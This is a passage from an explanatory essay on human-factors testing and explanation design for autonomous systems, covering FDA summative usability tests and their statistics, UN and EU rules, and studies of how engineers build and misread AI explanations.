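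The team defines success for each task before the test. FDA accepts speed as a measure only if speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. The 30-second limit for sending a porter would qualify, because it comes from the delivery deadline. Some critical knowledge doesn't show in behaviour, so the test also includes open questions, such as what the robot does when it approaches a glass door in low sun. Observers also record close calls, in which someone makes an error but corrects it before it causes harm.

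After the test, an interviewer asks about every error and close call. Participants can sometimes explain exactly what misled them, but they may not have noticed the error. More often, according to FDA, participants make no errors on critical tasks but point out something confusing that could have caused one.

The test has no numerical pass mark. The team traces each serious error to a cause and asks whether a design change could remove it. FDA doesn't accept a promise to provide more training or clearer instructions unless the manufacturer has new data showing that they work. It also doesn't accept a promise to fix the fault in the next version. A manufacturer can release a device with a known risk of serious error only if it shows that it can't practicably reduce the risk further and that the device's benefits outweigh that risk.

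Under these rules, the test shows whether people can perform their critical tasks with the whole product, of which the message is a small part. Unlike controlled studies of whether an explanation improves understanding, it has no comparison group, so it can't show that the new message is better than the old one.

### What a clean result from 15 people can show

Suppose all 15 operators send the porter to the right place. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{15}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this chance to 5%:

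$$(1-p)^{15}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 0.18.$$

So even if nobody fails the test, 18% of operators could still fail with this design. The robots lose their position about nine times a month, so at that rate an operator would mishandle one of these losses roughly every three weeks. With no failures, the hospital would need to test 59 people to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

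The same arithmetic gives the chance that a test will reveal a problem at least once.

| Share of users the problem affects | 5 people | 15 people | 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 45% |

FDA bases the figure of 15 on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Faulkner repeatedly drew smaller groups from the results and counted how many of the known problems each group found. Groups of 15 found 97% of them on average, and the worst group found 90%. Groups of five averaged 86%, but one found only 55%. Going from 15 people to 30 added two percentage points.

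Those percentages look much better than the figures in the table because they cover only problems the study had already identified. A problem that affects one user in a hundred has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60 participants, in which case it is never counted. Faulkner's study also tested only one program, and the percentages give trivial and dangerous problems equal weight.

The FDA calls the summative test primarily qualitative and says its purpose is to find the part of the interface that caused an error, so that the manufacturer can improve it. Fifteen people are enough to find a common fault. The FDA doesn't present the test as a measurement of how often people fail, but a hospital buying robots could easily read "no use errors in the summative test" as proof that errors are rare.

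The requirement written earlier for lost positions has a related weakness. It is met if 18 of 20 operators send the porter to the right place, but with two failures in 20, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%. A reviewer used to medical devices would also want to know what went wrong for the other two operators. If both read "Ward 5" as the fifth floor, the team could fix the label in a few minutes, but a pass mark of 18 would let them leave it alone. The requirement should make the team investigate every failure, even when the system passes the test.

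Monitoring in service can add to the evidence. At nine lost positions a month, the hospital would reach 59 cases in six to seven months. If operators handled all of them correctly, the limit would fall below 5%, but the evidence would be somewhat weaker because the same few operators would have handled many of the cases. The log also has to record where each porter went, because a porter who goes to the wrong floor and then finds the robot may never report the mistake.

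### When a change reopens the test

When a manufacturer changes a device, FDA allows the new test to cover only the tasks that the change affects. If the change is meant to fix a known problem, participants should also see both versions and say whether the new one could cause other difficulties. For the ward label, limiting the test this way would mean retesting how operators send a porter, but not how maintenance staff replace a battery.

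Since 1 August 2026, FDA has sorted applications into three categories, which its officials explained at a public meeting on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A manufacturer that modifies a device first asks whether the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling has changed. If none of them has, a short statement is enough. If any has changed but no critical task is affected, a written rationale is enough. If a critical task is affected, the manufacturer considers the complexity of the interface, its history of use and the existing safeguards, and decides whether to submit a new test.

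The officials gave the example of an implanted drug pump. Enlarging the reservoir changes the labelling but no critical task, so a rationale is enough. Replacing the monochrome screen on the pump's programmer with a touchscreen and new icons requires a full report with a new test.

Another of their examples is less reassuring for autonomous systems. A company improves the algorithm its software uses to detect gut lesions but doesn't change the interface. This update falls into the lowest category, which is sensible if the algorithm has improved in all cases. But the delivery robot's update didn't change the interface either, and it moved the robot's weak spot from glass doors to dark floors, so experienced operators took over in the wrong places.

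The manufacturer could catch this under FDA's scheme, because operators now need a new instruction, which counts as a change to the training. But it will only write the instruction if it already knows that the limits have changed. The robot's engineers should therefore also check whether the system now fails in different places, by running the old and new versions on the same recorded routes and comparing their failures. If the pattern has changed, they should repeat the test with experienced operators, even if the map looks exactly the same.

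FDA's categories determine only which documents a manufacturer submits. At the same meeting, an official confirmed that the categories don't affect which tests the manufacturer should run or to what standard.

### Military crews and airline cockpits

The US Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.95 (2022) requires weapons programmes to plan for human systems integration, which includes staffing, training and safety as well as display design. US law also requires major weapons programmes to undergo operational testing, which means field tests in realistic combat conditions, before full production. These tests are meant to show whether typical military users can fight with the equipment. The contractor's staff may take part only in jobs they would also do in combat, a rule with the same purpose as FDA's ban on employees as test participants.

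An operational test usually checks whether a whole crew completes its mission, whereas a medical test checks whether individuals complete their tasks. The hospital's equivalent of an operational test would be a simulated shift with an operator, porters and nurses, which succeeds if the antibiotic arrives on time. Such a test can reveal coordination failures that testing operators and porters separately would miss. For example, the operator may give the right location to a porter who is already carrying an urgent sample in the opposite direction.

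It is harder to tell why a crew failed, though, and crews are expensive. Fifteen people in three crews of five also provide less evidence than 15 people working alone, because crew members tend to succeed or fail together. If their results are correlated at 0.5, the 15 provide about as much evidence as five independent people. Seeing no failures among five people is compatible with a true failure rate of 45%. It makes sense to test individuals first, because their errors are easier to trace, and to reserve the full shift for problems of teamwork.

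Aircraft certification offers a way to decide how much testing a feature needs. European and US rules for large aeroplanes require cockpit equipment that lets pilots do their tasks and manage their errors. A manufacturer can support its case with a comparison to a certified design, an analysis, trials in a mock-up or simulator, or tests of the finished equipment. The more novel or complex the feature, the more the authorities expect pilots to have tried it. By the same reasoning, the delivery robot's battery indicator needs only a written justification, while a map that shows ten robots changing their own routes needs testing with people.

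### What ten Swedish professionals described

Car makers work differently from makers of medical devices, and many use agile development, in which small teams build a product in short cycles called sprints and decide much of what to build along the way. For *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2023), Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten professionals at Swedish automotive companies, including Volvo and the safety supplier Autoliv. Five were human-factors experts, four were engineers of automated vehicles, and one was both.

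Most described little or no direct contact between the experts and the developers. One expert said it happened "very rarely, unfortunately", and then only through the developers' group leader. Human-factors knowledge influenced the design of screens and controls much more than it influenced how the vehicle drives. This is a serious gap because people also judge a vehicle by how it moves, and an expert who sees only the dashboard can't comment on a lane change that alarms the passenger.

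Short sprints made it even harder to fit in human-factors tests. A trial with drivers is expensive and takes time to plan and run, while a team may have to settle a question within days. Only a few interviewees mentioned running such trials, and only for new functions. Software teams also rely on tests that a computer can repeat after every change. According to one expert, human-factors tests aren't formal enough to fit into that automated process.

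The interviewees' favourite remedy was to put a specialist in every team. One of them said that anyone outside the teams would struggle to get requirements across, but had also seen a company try this remedy and found that it "did not scale", because there weren't enough experts. Others wanted a common vocabulary, a way to store lessons from earlier projects, or a change in engineers' attitudes. Muhammad and colleagues also call for standard experimental set-ups, so that teams don't have to design each trial from scratch.

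The researchers interviewed ten people, whom they found through their own contacts in one country, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. Agile development wasn't a main topic at first. The researchers added it because the interviewees kept bringing it up, which suggests that the difficulty is real for them.

The same group then tested some remedies by interviewing a wider range of people. For *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024) approached 39 candidates and interviewed 13, from 12 companies around the world.

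| Proposed remedy | Reaction of the 13 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Make somebody clearly responsible for human-factors requirements | Mostly positive, some neutral, nobody against |
| Give human-factors expertise to key roles, such as the person who sets a team's priorities | Mostly positive or neutral, two against |
| Give the requirements a clear structure | Four positive, eight neutral, nobody against |
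| Link each requirement to its origin and its tests | Divided, with some calling it useless for development |

Of the remedies, clear responsibility has the best support. At one company, a woman split her time equally between setting the team's priorities and working on user experience, and the team began to write human-factors requirements itself. Having one person do both jobs gets around the shortage of experts. But the support comes from the opinions of people the researchers chose for their knowledge of human factors, and nobody compared the products of companies that had adopted a remedy with the products of companies that hadn't.

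Linking requirements to tests is useful when something changes, though the complaint may well be right that the links do nothing for the developer who is writing code this week. If a developer rewords the lost-position message, the link shows which user test no longer applies. Without the link, somebody has to remember which test that is.

Such links also help to partly solve the problem of formality. A computer can't check whether operators understand a message, but after every change it can check that the message appears within ten seconds, that its wording is the same as in the last user test, and that the robot still fails in the same places. If any of these checks fails, the team needs to test with people again. The team can also run a small formative test with a few operators every few sprints, using the current version, and keep the summative test for the frozen design. This schedule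 is a suggestion, and neither set of interviews tested it.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The other, a parallel global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

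Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July and gave countries six months from its notice to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task. They don't cover Ford's BlueCruise, which needs a driver to watch the road. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and report certain events after the vehicle goes into service. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

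Manufacturers must give users clear guidance on how an automated driving system works, how to operate it, what its limitations are and what precautions to take, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA. Paragraph 6.2.2.3.8.1 of Regulation 185 refers to whether a person's gaze is directed to the area relevant to the driving task, according to a list of late amendments on GlobalAutoRegs. In Newly Possible's online reference *Automated Driving Roles*, the term "user" covers occupants, drivers, passengers and fallback users, who must be ready to take over. The definition does not list pedestrians or people who supervise several vehicles remotely.

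A manufacturer can meet the duty to provide guidance with a document, but FIA points out that proving a vehicle can drive itself doesn't show that an everyday driver will know how to operate it safely. Whether the manufacturer also needs tests with users depends largely on the argument in its safety case. If the case assumes that a fallback user will take over within ten seconds, simulations of the vehicle can't show that users will do so, and an approval authority should ask for trials with ordinary drivers. A robotaxi that never hands over control needs much less testing with users. A modest test could check that passengers can find the stop button and know when it is safe to get out.

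Because there are few fixed criteria, two authorities could ask for different evidence on the same point. A guidance document is supposed to reduce such differences, but in spring 2026 the drafters were still planning to restructure and refine it for a meeting in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Fixed criteria can also give wrong results, as in the San Antonio crash, where the driver-monitoring camera applied its five-second rule exactly and still classed a distracted driver as attentive.

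### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to cars, but the EU has to take their requirements into account when it writes its vehicle rules.

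Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. A provider can meet most of these requirements with a well-written document, but can't establish that deployers can understand it without giving it to some of them. The levels in IEEE 7001 also leave open whether people can understand the information they are given.

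Article 14, on oversight, requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it is behaving abnormally, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The Act doesn't expressly require the provider to test any of these abilities with users.

"Enable" can be read as concerning either the product's features or what people can do with them. A provider could argue for the first reading, under which an engineer can document, without recruiting anybody, that the screen shows the limitations, the manual warns about over-reliance and the stop button works. Article 9 supports the second. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against measures defined in advance, and to make sure that the systems comply with the Act's requirements, including those in Articles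 13 and 14. Testing whether a person is able to notice abnormal behaviour requires human participants.

The second reading fits the purpose of the law better. Disclosure had weak results in the skin-lesion trial, so a sentence about over-reliance in a manual looks unlikely to achieve much. But the first reading costs less to follow, and for most of the uses on the Act's list the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to agree before the system goes on sale.

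A hospital that buys a high-risk system can act before courts or regulators settle this. As a deployer, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It can ask the provider for the summative test report and check how much training the participants had, how many robots they were watching, and which errors they made. If those participants had two days of training and the hospital plans to give its operators an hour, the test doesn't show how the hospital's operators will perform.

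## Which skills engineers need and which need a specialist

A hospital can only get a good summative test report if someone at the manufacturer knows how to run the test. In September 2021, the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, a publicly funded research programme, held a workshop on the skills engineers of these systems will need. Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn (2022) published the resulting draft list of 20 skills in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*. Ten are technical, including "human factors" and "explainability design and testing" as well as programming, machine learning and hardware design. The others range from teamwork to understanding regulation.

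The workshop is weak evidence for a curriculum. Forty experts attended the first session, which was mostly presentations, but only 14 stayed for the second, a drop that the organisers say concerns them. Those 14 split into three groups for an hour, and only one group had skills as its main topic. The organisers report that the experts considered all the technical skills necessary for every role, but they also call for research into whether everyone needs all of them. The workshop shows that some people in the field regard explanation design as part of engineering, but it can't show which engineers need this skill or how good at it they have to be.

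Naiseh and colleagues planned to turn the Hub's research into teaching materials and then study whether the listed skills were the right ones to teach. The materials followed, but there doesn't seem to be a tested version of the list. *Trustworthiness by design* (Moreau and Mousavi, 2024), which summarises research from the wider TAS programme, still describes specifying requirements for autonomous systems as "more a craft than a science". Moreau and Mousavi want engineers to work closely with psychologists, lawyers and other specialists. Ramchurn now leads Responsible AI UK, whose annual report (RAi UK, 2025) lists skills work for schools and early-career researchers. The organisation's projects suggest that training should fit the learner's profession, which is a reason to doubt that one list can serve everybody.

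### Competence as something a person can do

Someone who lists "human factors" on a CV may have read a chapter or run 20 studies. Test scores may not show how much they know either. For *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) recruited data scientists and received 400 responses with high scores on a validated test of AI literacy. In interviews, the team found that most of these participants knew less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. Self-ratings didn't help, because almost everyone rated themselves highly. The team had to recruit again, through universities, industry groups and trusted contacts.

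It is safer to define competence by tasks and to watch people do them. For the delivery robot, the work divides into three levels.

| Level | What the person can do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every engineer on the team | Spot an untestable requirement, log the cause of an action, and report changes that could affect users | Hand over ten requirements, five of them untestable, and ask for repairs |
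| The engineer responsible for explanations | Work out messages from operators' decisions, run a faithfulness check, and run a small formative test | Hand over the log of a stop with a wrong message planted in it |
| The human-factors specialist | Analyse use errors, design a controlled study, and plan the summative test | Hand over a flawed study plan and a recording of a use error |

A developer who makes the robot stop 0.8 metres from people instead of 0.5 doesn't need to know how to word a message. But the developer should realise that the robot will stop more often in narrow corridors, so the operator will have more messages to read, and should tell someone. Any engineer on the team who reads the requirement "The robot shall give a clear reason for every stop" should ask who the reason has to be clear to and how to check that it is.

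The engineer responsible for explanations needs to know more. For example, they should know that replaying a stop without the person isn't enough to confirm the explanation "Stopped for a person". They can also watch five operators use the map and fix a label that confuses them, but should know that this doesn't show the new label is better than the old one.

That comparison is a job for the specialist, who will notice, for example, that 12 answers from one operator don't count as 12 independent results. Analysing use errors also takes practice. If three of 15 operators send the porter to the wrong place, a specialist asks what each operator saw, and may trace the errors to faults in the map that the team can fix. An untrained reader may write "operator error" and recommend more training.

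Specialists can also draw out knowledge that users don't think to mention. In *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, Leahy and Siu (2024) propose a "robot task analysis" for this, and a table that connects people's unstated expectations to requirements. For example, nurses might assume that a robot will stay out of a resuscitation team's way, but not mention this in an interview because any porter would know it.

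These are levels of work, and in a small company one person may cover two of them. Skill at one level doesn't guarantee skill at the levels below it. A human-factors specialist who can't read the robot's logs, for example, will need an engineer to run the faithfulness check.

### Explanations that only their developers can read

The best evidence on what developers do with little training comes from two experiments by Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*. They gave 194 graduate students a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images. The students had to explain both the device in general and its individual results. Most had experience in data science or software engineering. The students had also received four hours of lectures and lab work on explainability, mainly about technical tools. The task was meant to take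 about eight hours.

The researchers judged that people without machine-learning expertise probably couldn't understand 88% of the solutions. Almost half of the explanations of individual results highlighted parts of the eye image with no description of what the highlighting meant. Handbooks for nurses used terms such as "kappa" and "confusion matrix". One student printed a row of raw numbers, one for each pixel along the top of the image.

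A policy required all the students to use plain language. In the second experiment, compliance also counted towards their grades. This made them include more of the required items, such as the system's limitations. More of their general explanations also described how people would use the device. But the explanations were still full of jargon, and only four explanations of individual results passed the researchers' test for an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old.

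Some students did much better with the same training. One told the patient the diagnosis, explained that it could lead to blindness, and ended, "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." This student seems to have done better because they started from what the patient had to do next.

In the first experiment, students also assessed their own work and often claimed to have complied with the policy when they clearly hadn't. They admitted that plain language was hard to write, but they didn't acknowledge how hard it is to know what a nurse or patient would want explained. This is the closest available evidence on whether people overrate explanations they built themselves. Nobody seems to have directly compared builders' confidence in an explanation with how well its users understand it.

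No nurse or patient read the explanations, though. The researchers judged them, and they accept that they may have been harsher than ordinary users. The students also had no clinicians to consult, whereas a product team might. No specialists did the same task, so the experiments don't measure how much better they would have done. Still, the researchers didn't need patients to recognise that an unexplained coloured patch on an eye scan is a poor explanation.

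Developers who judge an explanation by whether it would help them are likely to choose the wrong format for operators. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) observes that developers often prefer low-level numerical or interactive formats, which help with debugging, while operators need something they can interpret quickly. For example, the message "Localisation covariance exceeded threshold" is useful to the person who wrote the localisation software, but probably not to an operator.

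### Data scientists misread the tools too

Developers can also misunderstand explanations made for people like them. In a preregistered experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024, *Interpretability Gone Bad*) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five questions about a dataset and a model that predicts income. The control group had an ordinary programming notebook with hints. Two groups also had charts explaining the model, with one set from SHAP, a popular tool that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The last two groups had interactive tools.

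Practitioners with the static charts spent a fifth as long on the task as the control group and were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools took more effort to use and didn't solve the accuracy problem. In exploratory analyses, earlier experience with machine learning or explanation tools didn't protect people from mistakes, and less confident, more sceptical people tended to answer more accurately.

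The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers deliberately included in each question a wrong answer that looked right on the charts. This is a fair test of whether practitioners check what a chart seems to show, but nobody knows how often charts in real projects make a wrong answer look right.

In a 2026 study, Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore data on who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Novices tended to treat SHAP's charts as the truth about the data, while experts checked the charts against their own ideas and often ignored them. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults that lay in the data or the model, and only two told these apart correctly.

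On ten questions afterwards, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. The gap is slightly smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, so it isn't evidence that novices understood more. Experience also brought no visible advantage, at least on a small, well-known dataset. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. Both findings could be right if experts gain more from the explanations they use but are quicker to dismiss explanations.

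Some charts are hard to read even for experts. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how a model's inputs interact, all the participants were highly experienced in machine learning, yet they all struggled with the chart of interaction effects. Three eventually felt they understood it.

A clear explanation can mislead through what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people who misread what an explanation left unspecified were overconfident in their wrong answers. The participants hadn't built the explanations, but an engineer could easily make the same mistake. For example, a chart that gives "person nearby" a high score for the robot's stops doesn't show that the robot will move when the person leaves, though an engineer might conclude that it will.

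### Courses, certificates and what they have achieved

Most available courses are introductions. The Australian National University and the TAS Hub offer professionals a short online overview of trusted autonomous systems. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has an e-learning course, *Introduction to Trustworthy AI*. For teachers, Durham University's *EduRRI Toolkit* (2024), produced with the University of Nottingham, uses storytelling to teach ethics and responsible research.

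Other schemes are for the whole workforce. *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026) describes a national benchmark for England that covers writing prompts, reading simple dashboards and understanding the risks of AI. People who complete an approved course get a virtual badge. Innovate UK Business Connect's *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework & Resources* reports that a £7.5 million government training subsidy used its framework of workplace AI skills. These schemes may well be useful, but an engineer could earn the badge without testing an explanation on anyone.

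*Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), from the trade association techUK, describes responsible-AI work as a profession still defining its structure and boundaries. It suggests that professional bodies could develop certification that recognises several routes into the job and keeps ethics, auditing and compliance distinct. Human factors is an older profession whose bodies already certify practitioners. A human factors certificate is worth asking about, but it doesn't show that someone has worked on autonomous systems. An employer would learn more from the candidate's last study plan and what the team changed because of the results.

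Nobody appears to have measured whether training engineers in explanation design leads to explanations that users understand better. The closest studies concern general AI courses and rely on students' ratings of themselves:

- In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), students' confidence in detecting AI hallucinations rose by 1.45 standard deviations, but there was no control group.
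- In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), 11 students rated their ability to evaluate AI-generated code or explanations at 1.64 before a course and 2.36 after it.

Ratings like these are especially weak evidence here, since the students in the retinopathy experiments also thought they had done better than they had.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had used AI before gave in to wrong suggestions 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people who hadn't. With text explanations, the inexperienced group switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). The experienced group switched 36.9% of the time when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. These results are about experience rather than training, and people with AI experience may differ from others in many ways, so a course might not produce the same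 benefit.

Nahar and colleagues suggest a better course, in which students would draft an explanation, have others criticise it, revise it, and compare versions written for different people. They also point to medical schools, where actors play patients from a script so that students can practise explaining a diagnosis. A robot company could run a similar exercise for its engineers, with a real porter in place of the actor.

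A fairly simple trial could test this idea. Half of a group of engineers would spend an afternoon learning explanation software, and the other half would spend it having porters and nurses criticise their drafts. Each engineer would then write a message for a new kind of stop. Operators would act on each message without knowing which group had written it, and the trial would measure how often the operators did the right thing.

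### Train everybody or bring in specialists?

The argument for broad training is that developers already make most of the decisions, often with little oversight. Nahar and colleagues say most projects have no access to experts in designing explanations for users. One of the Swedish interviewees had seen a company try to put a specialist in every team and fail because there weren't enough specialists. A specialist who visits once a month also won't hear about changes made between visits, such as a new stopping distance.

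One argument for specialists is that most of the students still wrote for other developers after four hours of teaching. This shows that a short technical course isn't enough, but it is little evidence against a course on understanding users, which the students didn't get. The engineers and researchers at Daimler Truck had trouble even with established requirements techniques, which suggests that giving people a method isn't enough either.

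Cummings (2023) argues in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* that human-factors professionals should be involved throughout a system's life. One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its designers had decided not to alert the safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, and the car couldn't detect that the driver was distracted. Cummings attributes the death directly to these two design decisions. Nobody had identified the alert or distraction detection as an important requirement.

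A specialist would very likely have asked what happens when the driver isn't looking. But the article is a perspective piece that doesn't compare projects with and without specialists, so we can't tell from it whether the question would have changed the design. Nobles (2025) writes in *Human Factors Engineering in Explainable AI* that system designers often treat human factors as an afterthought. A specialist who arrives after the main decisions, or whom the project manager can ignore, may achieve very little. The specialist therefore needs the authority to delay a release over a critical task.

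Broad training can make scarce specialists more useful even if it doesn't make anyone a good designer of explanations. Suppose a robot maker's teams make 200 changes a week that users could notice. A specialist needs to look at 25 of them, but the company has only one specialist, who has time to review 40 changes. If the specialist picks changes at random, the reviews will cover about 5 of the 25. Now suppose engineers have learned to flag 60% of the changes that need attention, and also flag 10% of the other 175 by mistake. The specialist has time to review all the flagged changes, which include 15 that need attention and about 18 that don't. The reviews now cover 15 of the 25 changes instead of 5, and the engineers only had to spot the problems, without solving them.

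The 60% figure is invented, and engineers may do worse when judging their own work. They could check one another's changes. The specialist could then use the remaining reviews on changes that nobody flagged, to find what the engineers miss. Nahar and colleagues suggest language models as another source of early criticism, though they found them unreliable for part of their analysis. Newer models may do better, but a team should test them on explanations that users have already misunderstood.

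The best arrangement on present evidence is to teach every engineer to recognise and report problems, make one engineer responsible for the explanations in each product, and reserve the specialist for critical tasks and studies. If a company can't afford a permanent specialist, it should hire one for the risk analysis and again for the summative test. Hiring one only for the test would be a mistake, because design changes cost the most at that stage.

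Cummings also calls for a new workforce to maintain AI after release by looking after the data, checking the quality of models, and working with testers to learn the effects of problems in either. These people are needed because a model can become less accurate when the world changes, even if nobody changes the software. If the hospital lays dark flooring that the robot's training data didn't include, a maintainer may be the first to see errors increase. Retraining the model could take weeks, so the maintainer also has to know that operators need a new instruction that day.
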